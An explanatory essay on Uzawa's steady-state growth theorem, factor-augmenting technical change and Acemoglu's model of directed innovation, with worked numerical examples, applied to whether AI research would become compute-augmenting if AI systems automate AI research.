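# Uzawa's Theorem and Technical Change That Augments the Non-Accumulable Input

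## Inputs, technical change and the question about AI research

The economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved his theorem about economic growth in 1961. It concerns economies in which one input, such as machines, grows along with output and another, such as workers, does not. Such an economy can grow at a steady pace only if technical progress has the same effect as multiplying the number of workers.

AI laboratories may come to have a similar pair of inputs, one of which can grow much faster than the other. If AI systems become able to do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory could run thousands of copies, and each improvement in its algorithms would let the same chips run more of them. But the laboratory also needs chips to test ideas, and it can get new ones only as fast as factories supply them. Would research methods then improve mainly by getting more out of each chip?

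Cognitive labor is the thinking work in AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. Experimental compute is the computing power used to run research experiments, not to run AI researchers or train models for release. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. In that paper, training compute matters because more of it makes models more capable, while experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labor and so limit research progress.

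Research progress is compute-augmenting when better methods let researchers learn as much from the same chips as they previously would have from more experimental compute. For example, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe a laboratory with just enough research compute for one experiment at the scale of its largest model. It could instead run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of that scale, if their results carried over to the full scale.

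This differs from algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By their count, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time for matching GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. That is a large gain in research output, but it does not show whether researchers got better at economizing on experiments.

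The premise that chips grow slowly also needs some care, because their number has grown quickly so far. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that the total number of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grows two- to threefold. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, though the share used for research and training fell to about half. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. So compute per human researcher has probably been rising. The scarcity at issue would appear if AI labor began to multiply faster than chips.

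### A production function in numbers

A production function gives the output obtained from given amounts of inputs at a given date. Growth economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. This assumption is natural enough for a factory, since one can build a second factory next to the first, but it is less obvious for research, because two identical teams may make the same discovery. Whitfill and Wu keep the assumption for research effort and use a separate exponent to represent the loss from working in parallel.

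An input's factor share is the fraction of output, or of cost, that goes to pay for it. In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. If returns to scale are also constant, the shares add up to one.

How the shares change depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. If σ is 0.5 and an hour of chip time becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to an hour of research labor, the laboratory cuts its use of compute relative to labor by only about 5 percent. Compute's share of the budget rises because its relative price has risen by more than its relative quantity has fallen. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when σ is above one. With gross substitutes, the input that becomes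 more expensive loses share.

The standard function for working with σ is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With capital K, labor L and equal weights on the two, output is

Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, the inner and outer exponents all equal −1, and the expression simplifies to Y = 2KL/(K + L). Capital's share is L/(K + L) and labor's is K/(K + L), so each input's share rises with the quantity of the other.

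Start with one unit of each. Output is 1 and each input takes half. Now multiply labor by ten. Output becomes 20/11, or about 1.82, and labor's share falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. Ten times the workers have bought 82 percent more output, and no number of further workers would quite double the original amount. The same experiment comes out very differently at other values of σ:

| σ | Output after labor rises tenfold | Labor's share afterwards | Output as labor grows without limit |
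|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 9% | approaches 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 50% | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 76% | no ceiling |

In the same economy, with σ = 0.5, ten units of labor and one of capital, doubling labor raises output by 5 percent, while doubling capital raises it by 83 percent. If K stands for experimental compute and L for cognitive labor, a method that acts like adding chips is worth far more than one that acts like adding researchers. This is the intuition behind the expectation that research methods will turn toward saving compute. However, the calculation covers only the value of such a method, and a laboratory would also care how hard it is to find.

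Nobody has settled whether the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in AI research is above or below one. Whitfill and Wu give intuitions for both. Labor might substitute for compute, because researchers with more time can design experiments carefully, run small ones and drop unpromising ideas. Or the two might be complements, because researchers eventually have to test ideas at a scale that uses many chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this need for compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to the claim that AI could rapidly improve itself without additional hardware.

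Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ from the spending of four laboratories. They got 2.58 when they treated research compute as the input, and a figure indistinguishable from zero when they instead counted experiments near the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive.

### Augmenting an input and raising its reward

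Technical change alters the production function itself. Economists often describe the change by putting a multiplier on each input:

Y = F(BK, AL)

A rise in A is labor-augmenting technical change, and a rise in B is capital-augmenting. Both are factor-augmenting, and Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that such change acts like an increase in the effective units of one input. Land-, energy- and compute-augmenting change work the same way, with the multiplier on a different input.

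The label "labor-augmenting" describes an invention's effect on output, not where the invention came from. Groth (2013), in *Balanced growth theorems*, warns against reading labor-augmenting progress as progress that originates with labor. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2003), in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change*, suggests electricity and computers as plausible examples of labor-augmenting progress, since they widened the range of tasks that workers can do. His capital-augmenting example is the Bessemer process for making steel, which cut the cost of capital and other non-labor inputs.

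When σ is below one, a labor-augmenting invention lowers labor's share of output. In the earlier example, with one unit of each input and σ = 0.5, raising A from 1 to 10 has the same effect on output as raising the number of workers from one to ten. Output again rises to 1.82 and labor's share again falls to 9 percent. But there is still only one worker, whose pay falls from 0.50 to about 0.17, while the capital owner's income rises from 0.50 to 1.65.

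Economists therefore keep a separate word, bias, for the effect on relative rewards. Technical change is biased toward an input if it raises that input's marginal product relative to the other's. Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, derives the connection from the CES function. With equal weights, the marginal product of capital divided by that of labor is

(B/A)^((σ−1)/σ) × (K/L)^(−1/σ)

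Capital-augmenting change is biased toward capital when σ is above one, because the exponent on B/A is positive, and toward labor when σ is below one, because the exponent is negative.

His intuition for the reversal uses the extreme case of σ = 0, where the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If the two are exactly matched and one becomes slightly more productive, some of its services have nothing to pair with, and its price drops to zero. When σ is between zero and one, the effect is less drastic, but relative rewards still shift toward the input that the invention did not augment.

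For an AI laboratory, this means that compute's share of research spending can be a misleading guide to which input technical progress augments. If σ = 0.5 and the laboratory uses one unit of experimental compute and ten of cognitive labor, compute accounts for 91 percent of research cost. A method that doubles what each chip yields lowers that share to 83 percent, while an invention that makes each researcher twice as productive raises it to 95 percent. If the quantities of chips and labor have not changed, a rising compute share therefore points to progress that augments labor rather than compute.

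At σ = 1, even the distinction between capital- and labor-augmenting change disappears. The CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (BK)^a × (AL)^(1−a), where a is capital's constant share. The two technology terms combine into a single number, B^a × A^(1−a), that multiplies the inputs. If a is one third, doubling B raises output by 26 percent, and so does raising A by 41 percent, whatever the quantities of capital and labor. The two changes therefore cannot be distinguished using data on inputs, output and shares. Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, accordingly treat them as equivalent in the Cobb-Douglas case.

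The direction of technical change is a meaningful question only where the elasticity of substitution, σ, differs from one. For capital and labor in whole economies, it probably does. The early estimates that Acemoglu cites are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. He also objects that σ = 1 would keep income shares fixed, whereas labor's share in the United States and France has swung, sometimes for ten or twenty years. The evidence for AI research is less clear, because one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is above one and the other is below.

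### Inputs that accumulate, and steady growth

An accumulable input is one whose stock people build out of output, so in steady growth it grows as fast as output. Capital is the usual example, since output that is not consumed becomes new capital. Suppose capital is worth three times a year's output, investment takes 24 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Investment then adds 8 percent to the capital stock, and after wear the stock grows by 3 percent. If output grew faster than 3 percent, investment would rise relative to the stock and capital would grow faster too, so capital's growth rate stays constant only if output grows at the same rate.

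A non-accumulable input grows at a rate that does not respond to output. Labor is the standard case, though an imperfect one, because a richer society can educate its workers. Acemoglu checks whether education could keep up with capital. Schooling in the postwar United States raised the workforce's human capital by roughly 0.6 percent a year, while the capital stock grew by about 4 percent a year.

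In an AI laboratory, cognitive labor is the candidate for the accumulable input, because research produces better algorithms, which let the laboratory run more AI researchers. Experimental compute is the non-accumulable input, as labor is in the wider economy. The analogy is loose because a laboratory whose models earn more money can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models, while Whitfill and Wu avoid it by considering only the short run and holding everything except the algorithms fixed. Chips count as non-accumulable only over a period too short for the laboratory to buy many more with new revenue.

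A balanced growth path is one on which every quantity grows at a constant rate, though the rates may differ. The workforce might grow by 1 percent a year while output and capital both grow by 3 percent.

Growth economists had an empirical reason to want models with balanced growth paths. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a list of "stylized facts" about capitalist economies as a starting point for theory. Output per worker and capital per worker grow steadily, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the division of income between profits and wages show no trend. A balanced growth path in the standard model reproduces these facts. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) point out in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* that it also determines where a model ends up in the long run, which makes the model easier to solve.

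Kaldor gave no data of his own for these facts and relied on what others had documented about the years before 1950. Herrendorf and colleagues checked the United States and Britain after the Second World War and found that constant trends still describe most of the record reasonably well. In their American figures, the gross return on capital centers on about 11 percent and capital on about 2.9 times GDP, which implies that capital receives roughly 32 percent of income and labor 68 percent. But growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and labor's share in the United States has fallen since 1990, so steady growth is a fair first approximation but a worse one for recent decades. Groth concludes that anyone who accepts Kaldor's facts and wants a model to match them needs one capable of balanced growth, which requires labor-augmenting technical change.

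## Capital and labor: why steady growth needs labor-augmenting change

Uzawa's theorem belongs to the one-sector growth model, in which an economy makes a single good that people can either consume or add to the stock of capital. Three equations describe the model:

Y = F(K, L; t)

Change in K per year = Y − C − δK

L = L₀e^(nt)

Capital K and labor L produce output Y. The t after the semicolon lets the production function change over time in any way that preserves constant returns to scale. C is consumption, so people save Y − C and turn it into capital, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Labor grows continuously at the rate n, so after t years it has grown by a factor of e^(nt).

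Now suppose that this economy is on a balanced growth path, that output grows at the rate g, and that some output always goes into new capital. According to the theorem, output along that path is

Y = F(K, e^((g−n)t)L; 0)

The zero denotes the production function at date 0. Technology may have changed in many ways since then, but output at date t equals what the date-0 technology would produce if there were e^((g−n)t) times as many workers. Only labor has a multiplier, which grows at the rate g − n, the growth rate of output per worker.

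Uzawa usually gets the credit for this result. Jones and Scrimgeour have no doubt that he proved it, but they could not find a clear statement of it in his 1961 article. Uzawa mainly wanted to show that labor-augmenting change is equivalent to "Harrod-neutral" change, which leaves capital's share of income unchanged as long as the interest rate is constant. Joan Robinson had made that argument with diagrams in 1938. The result about steady growth follows easily from this equivalence, but for decades nobody wrote out the argument in full generality. A textbook by Barro and Sala-i-Martin came closest, but it assumed from the start that technical change augments inputs at constant rates, so it did not rule out steady growth under other kinds of technical change.

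Jones and Scrimgeour closed this gap in 2004. Schlicht (2006), in *A Variant of Uzawa's Theorem*, gave a proof that takes only a few lines and assumes nothing about how people save or how markets set wages and profits. He thought the difficulty of the original proof might explain why so few people understood the result, and listed fifteen textbooks that in his view did not treat it intelligibly. Jones and Scrimgeour (2008), in *A New Proof of Uzawa's Steady-State Growth Theorem*, adopted his argument and called it elegant.

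### The proof

The proof starts by showing that capital must grow at the same rate as output. Suppose capital grows at a constant rate k. Investment must cover both this growth and depreciation, so it equals (k + δ)K. Since k + δ is constant, investment also grows at the rate k.

Output is the sum of consumption and investment, and on a balanced growth path all three grow at constant rates. This is possible only if the three rates are equal. Suppose instead that consumption is 76 percent of output and grows by 2 percent a year, while investment is the other 24 percent and grows by 3 percent. Output grows by 2.24 percent at first, but by about 2.46 percent after a century, because investment has become a larger part of the total. Equal growth rates imply that k = g and, as Schlicht notes, that the economy saves a constant fraction of its output.

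The rest of the proof scales up the economy of date 0:

1. Y₀ = F(K₀, L₀; 0)
2. e^(gt)Y₀ = F(e^(gt)K₀, e^(gt)L₀; 0)
3. Y = F(K, e^((g−n)t)L; 0)

Line 1 gives output at the start. Line 2 multiplies both inputs by e^(gt), which also multiplies output by e^(gt) because returns to scale are constant. Line 3 completes the proof by rewriting line 2 in terms of the quantities at date t. Output and capital have both grown at the rate g, so e^(gt)Y₀ is Y and e^(gt)K₀ is K. Labor has grown only at the rate n, so L₀ equals e^(−nt)L, and e^(gt)L₀ equals e^((g−n)t)L.

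Suppose output and capital grow by 3 percent a year and the workforce by 1 percent. After 35 years, both output and capital are 2.86 times their starting levels. Producing that much with the original technology would take 2.86 times the original workforce, but the workforce is only 1.42 times as large. Each worker must therefore count as about two original workers. If output grew more slowly than the workforce, this multiplier would shrink instead, as Irmen (2013) points out in *A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem*.

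Groth (2016), in *A growing economy*, a chapter of his lecture notes, explains the result by considering one unit of output, which takes K/Y of capital and L/Y of labor to make. When technology improves, making that unit takes less of at least one input. K/Y is constant on a balanced growth path, so the whole improvement has to appear as a fall in labor per unit of output. In the example above, each unit needs half as many workers after 35 years and the same amount of capital.

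Groth also stresses that the theorem's proof assumes nothing about markets, institutions or people's behavior. The theorem holds whether technical progress arrives from outside or costs money to produce.

### Why capital's share would otherwise drift

Jones and Scrimgeour explain the result through the income that capital earns. Capital's marginal product equals its share of output divided by K/Y. K/Y is constant on the steady-growth path, so if capital's share is also constant, so is its marginal product. But capital per worker keeps rising, which would normally lower the marginal product because of diminishing returns. Labor-augmenting progress at the rate g − n prevents this fall because effective labor then grows exactly as fast as capital.

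Their 2004 proof builds on this idea. For any production function with constant returns, a 1 percent rise in K/Y raises output per worker by α/(1 − α) percent, where α is capital's share. With a share of one third, that is half a percent. If the share is constant, so is this response, and technology can only multiply output per worker by a factor A(t) that is the same at every level of K/Y. This has the same effect as multiplying the workforce by A(t). This version assumes constant shares, while Schlicht's does not.

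A growth-accounting formula that Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2017), in *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa*, use makes it easy to see what goes wrong when technology augments capital instead. With B as the multiplier on capital and A as the multiplier on labor,

Growth of Y = α × (growth of B + growth of K) + (1 − α) × (growth of A + n)

On a balanced growth path, K grows as fast as Y. If B also grows, effective capital BK grows faster than output, and effective labor AL must grow more slowly than output. Effective capital per effective worker therefore keeps rising. Unless the elasticity of substitution σ is one, this changes the factor shares, which are the weights in the formula, and growth cannot stay constant.

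The table follows an economy with σ = 0.5 and a constant workforce, once with B growing by 1 percent a year and once with A growing by 1 percent a year. In both cases, the economy invests 18 percent of output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Output starts at 1, and capital is initially worth three times annual output and earns a third of output.

| Year | Growth, B rising | Output, B rising | Capital's share, B rising | Growth, A rising | Output, A rising | Capital's share, A rising |
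|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66% | 1.00 | 33% | 1% | 1.00 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.43% | 1.11 | 26% | 1% | 1.22 | 33% |
| 40 | 0.29% | 1.20 | 20% | 1% | 1.49 | 33% |
| 60 | 0.21% | 1.26 | 16% | 1% | 1.82 | 33% |

With capital-augmenting progress, effective capital at first grows by about 2 percent a year, half from better technology and half from additional machines. Capital's share is one third, so output grows by about two thirds of a percent. As effective capital becomes abundant, its share falls, so each 1 percent improvement adds less to output. The gross return on capital drops from 11.1 percent to 4.8 percent over the sixty years. Saving more would not sustain growth, because with σ = 0.5 and a fixed amount of effective labor, output can never exceed 1.5 times its starting level.

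With labor-augmenting progress, effective labor, capital and output all grow by 1 percent a year, so factor shares and the return on capital stay constant. Part of the gap between the two cases arises because labor has the larger share of output, so a 1 percent improvement in labor raises output more from the start. That does not explain why growth slows in only one case.

The outcome depends on σ. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, where σ = 1, capital's share would stay at one third and growth would settle at 0.5 percent a year. This is consistent with the theorem because capital- and labor-augmenting change are equivalent when σ = 1. If σ were 2, capital's share would rise over time and growth would eventually speed up.

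*Bubble Economics* (2023) argues that even the slightest capital-augmenting progress removes the steady state, and that the resulting unbalanced growth leads to bubbles in asset prices. This is mathematically correct, but a small amount of such progress has only small effects for a long time. If B grew by 0.1 percent a year in the economy above, alongside 1 percent growth in A, capital's share would fall from 33 percent to about 30 percent over a century. This would be hard to distinguish from steady growth in national accounts. Growth that has looked roughly steady for some decades is therefore evidence that capital-augmenting progress was small or that σ was close to one, but weaker evidence that there was no such progress.

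### The input that accumulates

Nothing in the proof depends on capital being machinery. Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, prove a version with any number of other inputs, X₁ to X_J, such as labor, land and energy. If these grow at the rates n₁ to n_J, output on a balanced growth path is

Y = F(K, e^((g−n₁)t)X₁, …, e^((g−n_J)t)X_J; 0)

The proof is the same as before. Multiplying every date-0 input by e^(gt) raises output by the same factor. Capital has grown by that factor, so it needs no multiplier. Every other input needs a multiplier that grows at output's growth rate minus the input's own. If output grows by 3 percent a year, the workforce by 1 percent and land not at all, the multiplier on labor grows by 2 percent and the one on land by 3 percent.

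The other inputs may grow for any reason, including decisions people make within the model, as long as their growth rates are constant. Some output may also go to research or to raising children. Casey and Horii point out that K differs from the other inputs only because the model includes a rule for how it accumulates, which is in proportion to saved output. K can stand for any input, or combination of inputs, that accumulates this way. In a preindustrial economy where population rises in proportion to output, labor could belong in K. Li and Huang (2016) conclude in *A variant of Uzawa's steady-state theorem in a Malthusian model* that steady growth in such an economy requires technical change to augment only land, not labor.

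Irmen shows that steady growth can include capital-augmenting progress when capital stops accumulating. Suppose people consume everything that could be turned into new capital, so the existing capital wears out by 5 percent a year. Output can still grow steadily by 3 percent a year, but only if capital-augmenting technology improves by 8 percent a year, which offsets the wear and keeps effective capital growing as fast as output. Steady growth therefore rules out capital-augmenting progress only because of the way capital accumulates.

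A related objection concerns the assumption that one unit of saved output always makes one unit of capital. Li, Huang and Zhou (2013), in *Revisiting the Steady-State Equilibrium Conditions of Neoclassical Growth Models*, add the cost of installing new machines. If the new capital from an extra unit of saving falls by 1 percent a year while capital-augmenting technology improves by 1 percent a year, effective capital can still keep pace with output. They conclude that Uzawa's theorem covers only a special case.

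Their point about the accumulation equation is sound, but it weakens Uzawa's theorem less than it seems to. In their worked example, installation costs exactly offset capital-augmenting technology because the example assumes that the two rise at the same rate. If capital is measured by the output spent on it rather than by the number of machines, the capital-augmenting term disappears and technical change again takes Uzawa's labor-augmenting form.

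The same proof applies to an AI laboratory if cognitive labor grows in proportion to research output and experimental compute grows more slowly. The multiplier then falls on compute alone, so a steady path requires compute-augmenting progress. If cognitive labor grew only half as fast as research output, scaling up the date-0 laboratory would put a multiplier on labor too. The argument also requires research to have constant returns to the two inputs together.

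### Requirement and prediction

The formula in the theorem describes how much an economy produces. Casey and Horii call it a representation of technology and warn that it need match the true production function only on the balanced growth path. It can be wrong even slightly off that path.

Suppose that over 35 years inventions change the shape of the production function so that capital earns half of output instead of a third, while output stays on its steady path. The formula still gives the right level of output. But 10 percent more capital would now raise output by about 5 percent, whereas the formula, with its date-0 technology and σ = 0.5, implies about 3 percent. Casey and Horii show that the formula gives the correct marginal products if factor shares are constant along the path, and the correct elasticity of substitution between capital and another input if that elasticity is constant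 too, neither of which the theorem guarantees.

The labor-augmenting representation is not always the only one. When capital has an elasticity of substitution of one with some third input, other formulas with capital-augmenting progress fit the same path. This possibility matters for the United States since 1960. We therefore cannot use the theorem to determine what engineers invented. Better machines and better-trained workers could lead to the same labor multiplier.

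An economy may also spend a long time away from its balanced growth path. Russell (2011), in *On Harrod Neutral Technical Change. Uzawa Revisited*, cites earlier work in which, for reasonable parameter values, reaching the steady state takes longer than anyone alive at the start will live. He concludes that we can learn little from the theorem about how real economies behave. How serious this is depends on how close to the path one needs to be. In the labor-augmenting example above, an economy that starts slightly off its path closes half the gap in about 17 years and nine tenths of it in just under 60. At that speed, the path is a useful guide over a century but not over a decade.

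If growth is steady, the theorem implies that technical change must be labor-augmenting, but it gives no reason to expect steady growth. Economists who accept the theorem have therefore drawn opposite conclusions. Groth infers labor-augmenting progress from steady growth, whereas Schlicht starts from the technology. He sees no reason why inventions should take such a special form, so he calls steady growth "a highly singular and therefore highly improbable case." He recalls that around 1970 many theorists, including himself, gave up on growth theory because they did not want to build on such shaky foundations.

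The disagreement is about evidence and incentives, so further work on the proof could not resolve it. Acemoglu tried to resolve it by showing that inventors have reasons of their own to choose labor-augmenting projects. Schlicht doubts that such theories help, because they require the set of possible inventions to stay the same for decades or even centuries. In the published version of his article, Irmen describes the purely labor-augmenting steady states of these models as mainly an artifact of their mathematics. The models combine capital accumulation with constant returns, so any steady state they reach has to obey Uzawa's theorem, whatever the inventors in them want. Incentives can still explain whether an economy that starts elsewhere would move toward such a state, which the theorem leaves open.

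## Acemoglu's economy of profit-seeking inventors

Economists first tried to explain the direction of technical change in the 1960s. William Fellner suggested in 1961 that firms would try to save labor because wages were rising and people expected them to keep rising. Three years later, Charles Kennedy argued that innovation would keep the shares of capital and labor constant. Paul Samuelson then modeled firms that choose whichever kind of progress cuts their costs fastest. Acemoglu returned to this work in 2000 and replaced the firms in it with inventors who earn their income from patents.

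### Kennedy's frontier

Kennedy's innovation possibilities frontier describes the combinations of technical progress a firm can choose from. Let a be the annual growth rate of A, the multiplier on labor, and b the annual growth rate of B, the multiplier on capital. A firm can raise b only by lowering a, and each further increase in b of the same size requires a larger reduction in a.

If capital accounts for a fraction α of a firm's costs, making every machine 1 percent more productive cuts the cost of a given output by α percent. Costs therefore fall at the rate

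αb + (1 − α)a

One more unit of b adds α to this rate, while the accompanying loss of a reduces it by 1 − α times that loss. The firm does best where the two effects are equal:

−da/db = α/(1 − α)

The left side is the amount of labor-augmenting progress that the firm gives up for one more unit of capital-augmenting progress. The firm is willing to give up more when capital makes up a larger share of its costs.

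Take the frontier a = 2 − b/2 − b²/4, with both rates in percent a year. The condition then gives b = 2α/(1 − α) − 1, and firms choose as follows:

| Capital's share | Capital-augmenting progress (b) | Labor-augmenting progress (a) | Fall in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00% | 1.25% | 1.13% |
| 40% | 0.33% | 1.81% | 1.22% |
| 33% | 0 | 2.00% | 1.33% |
| 25% | −0.33% | 2.14% | 1.52% |

Suppose capital's share starts at 50 percent and σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 0.5. In steady growth, capital grows as fast as output, so if b, the rate of capital-augmenting progress, is 1 percent, effective capital would outgrow output by 1 percent a year. Because σ is below one, this lowers capital's share, and firms respond by choosing a smaller b until the share reaches one third and b is zero. If the share starts below one third, firms let their machines become slightly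 less productive in exchange for faster labor-augmenting progress, and capital's share rises. Either way, the economy ends up with 2 percent labor-augmenting progress, no capital-augmenting progress, and a capital share determined by the slope of the frontier at b = 0.

Samuelson had noticed that capital accumulation would tilt progress toward labor, and Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps studied a similar economy in 1966. *Endogenous Capital- and Labor-Augmenting Technical Change in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Irmen and Tabaković, 2015) states that these theories share a steady state with purely labor-augmenting progress, and that this steady state is unstable if σ is above one. In the example, if σ were above one, capital-augmenting progress would raise capital's share, so firms would choose still more of that kind of progress.

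### Who pays for research?

William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that the theory did not explain who did the research, who financed it or how it was priced. In the theory, the firm chooses a point on the frontier and progress follows automatically. Irmen and Tabaković add that the firm's goal is arbitrary, since it seeks only to cut costs as fast as possible at the current moment, and that the theory assumes the frontier rather than deriving it.

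With constant returns to scale, a competitive firm that pays capital and labor their marginal products has no revenue left to pay inventors who make its machines or workers more productive. Acemoglu therefore uses patents to give inventors an income that competition would otherwise remove.

### Goods, patents and scientists

The economy in Acemoglu's model makes two kinds of goods, one with labor alone and the other with capital alone. It combines the goods of each kind into a bundle, then combines the two bundles into final output with an elasticity of substitution σ.

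Inventing a new labor-made good raises the productivity of labor because variety is valuable. In a special case, the size of a bundle is the square of the sum of the square roots of the quantities in it. A hundred workers who make 100 units of a single good produce a bundle of 100. If they make 25 units each of four goods, the bundle is (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or 400, which is what four times as many workers would produce with a single good. The number of labor-made goods is therefore A, the number of capital-made goods is B, and output is F(BK, AL) as before. In the general version, A and B are powers of these numbers.

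The first firm to invent a good gets a permanent patent on it. As a monopolist, it charges a fixed markup over its costs. In the special case, the price is twice the cost, so profit equals cost. Workers earn wL in total and are spread evenly over A goods, so each labor patent yields a profit of wL/A a year. Each capital patent yields rK/B, where r is the rental rate of a machine.

A fixed number of scientists do the inventing, and each chooses a field. Acemoglu assumes that they stand on the shoulders of giants: the number of new goods a scientist finds is proportional to the number already in that field. Suppose there are 100 scientists and each expands their field by 0.02 percent a year. A scientist in the labor field then finds 0.0002 × A new goods a year, and each new good earns wL/A. When we multiply the two, A cancels:

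Return to a scientist in the labor field: proportional to wL

Return to a scientist in the capital field: proportional to rK

If the number of labor-made goods doubles while the wage bill stays the same, each patent earns half as much, but each scientist finds twice as many new goods. The two effects cancel, so if inventions are equally easy to find in both fields, scientists choose the capital field when capital earns more than half of the combined income of capital and labor. If capital inventions were twice as easy to find, they would choose it when capital's share exceeded one third.

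This differs from Fellner's idea that inventors economize on whatever is expensive. High wages attract inventors to the labor field, but so does a large number of workers, because it gives labor-augmenting inventions a larger market. Acemoglu calls these the price effect and the market size effect. When σ is below one, making an input scarcer raises its price by more than it shrinks its market, so scarcity attracts inventors to that input.

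### Why only labor-augmenting progress lasts

Households in the model decide how much to save. If consumption grows at a constant rate g, the interest rate has to be

r = θg + ρ

where ρ measures impatience and θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. With g at 2 percent, ρ at 2 percent and θ at 1.5, the interest rate is 5 percent. If machines earned more than this, people would save more and the extra machines would bring the return down.

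A machine's rental is B times the earnings of a unit of effective capital, and those earnings are constant on a balanced path. A constant interest rate therefore keeps B constant while A grows as fast as K, as Uzawa's theorem requires.

Acemoglu adds that scientists are willing to behave this way. On the balanced path, labor's income grows because wages rise, and capital's income grows equally fast because there are more machines. So if labor earns more at the start, it earns more forever, and no scientist has a reason to leave the labor field. All 100 work on labor-augmenting inventions, and output grows by 2 percent a year.

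This outcome is compatible with any capital share up to the break-even point, so the economy has many balanced growth paths, and its starting position determines which one it reaches. This changes if technologies become obsolete, for example if half a percent of the goods in each field disappear every year. B would then shrink without research on capital, so 25 scientists have to work on replacements. The other 75 add 1.5 percent a year to the labor-made goods, or 1 percent after obsolescence. Scientists will work in both fields only if both pay equally well, so capital's share now has to be exactly at the break-even point. Progress is purely labor-augmenting only in net terms, since a quarter of all research still concerns capital.

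Acemoglu gets the same result when inventors improve the quality of existing machines instead of creating new goods, and also when ordinary workers can move into research.

### Starting with a high capital share

Suppose σ is 0.5, the two fields are equally difficult and capital's share starts at 60 percent. At first, every scientist works in the capital field. B grows by 2 percent a year and A does not grow. If the stock of machines also grows by 2 percent a year, effective capital grows by 4 percent while effective labor stays constant.

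After about ten years, capital's share has fallen to 50 percent. Output has risen by 25 percent and wages by 56 percent, but capital's total income has risen by only 4 percent, although all the inventions made machines more useful. The scientists then switch to the labor field, and capital-augmenting progress stops.

Capital's share may keep falling for a while. If the return on machines is still 20 percent higher than the long-run interest rate when the scientists switch, people add machines faster than A grows, and the share settles at about 46 percent. With some obsolescence, B would then slowly shrink until the share was back at 50 percent.

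An economy can also start with a capital share below 50 percent but too little capital-augmenting technology, B, to support the long-run interest rate. Scientists first work on labor-augmenting technology, A, which grows faster than the stock of machines until capital's share reaches 50 percent. They then work on both technologies for a time, and the share stays at 50 percent. Once B is high enough to support that interest rate, they stop improving it.

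All these paths lead to labor-augmenting progress, which the theorem could not establish. But in the first economy, progress is only capital-augmenting for the first ten years. Using the model to predict the direction of research over a decade therefore requires knowing the factor shares.

Public policy has little influence on the long-run direction of technical change in this model. A minimum wage that reduces employment raises labor's share at first, but it also lowers the return on capital. People save less until the return recovers. Labor's share then falls back, but employment stays lower. In the published version of the article, Acemoglu concludes that tax policy typically changes factor shares in the short run but has little or no effect on them in the long run.

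### When σ is above one

Suppose that σ is 2 and capital's share again starts at 60 percent. Scientists choose the capital field as before, but their inventions now raise capital's share. If B and the stock of machines each grew by 2 percent a year, the share would reach 73 percent after thirty years. The return on a machine would be almost 50 percent higher than at the start, so people would save more and the stock of machines would grow faster than 2 percent a year. Scientists never have a reason to switch fields, and growth keeps accelerating.

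Acemoglu's 2000 paper concludes that an economy with σ above one never reaches a balanced growth path, apart from one special case. That conclusion is too strong when technologies do not become obsolete. Suppose σ is 2 and B is low enough that machines earn the long-run interest rate when capital's share is 30 percent. Labor earns more than capital, so all scientists work on raising A, which grows by 2 percent a year. The stock of machines keeps pace, and capital's share stays at 30 percent. B would have to jump by more than two thirds for the share to eventually exceed 50 percent and start the explosion.

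If technologies do become obsolete, this economy slowly drifts in the opposite direction. All research would still augment labor, so nobody would replace the lost capital-made goods. At half a percent a year, capital's share would fall from 30 percent to about 18 percent over a century. The direction of technical change therefore depends on where the economy starts if σ is above one, but it ends up labor-augmenting from any starting point if σ is below one.

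### Spillovers and saving

The variable A cancels out of the return to research only because spillovers within each field are exactly proportional. To show how much this matters, Acemoglu considers a variant in which inventors spend final output on research and past inventions do not help them. A given budget then yields the same number of new goods however many already exist, so inventors compare wL/A with rK/B.

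Suppose that for 35 years all progress is labor-augmenting and the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Wages, the number of labor-made goods and the stock of machines all double. A new labor patent earns the same as before because wL and A have both doubled. A new capital patent earns twice as much because K has doubled and B has not changed. Eventually, inventors will return to the capital field. Both kinds of progress then continue and the return on capital keeps rising, so balanced growth is impossible.

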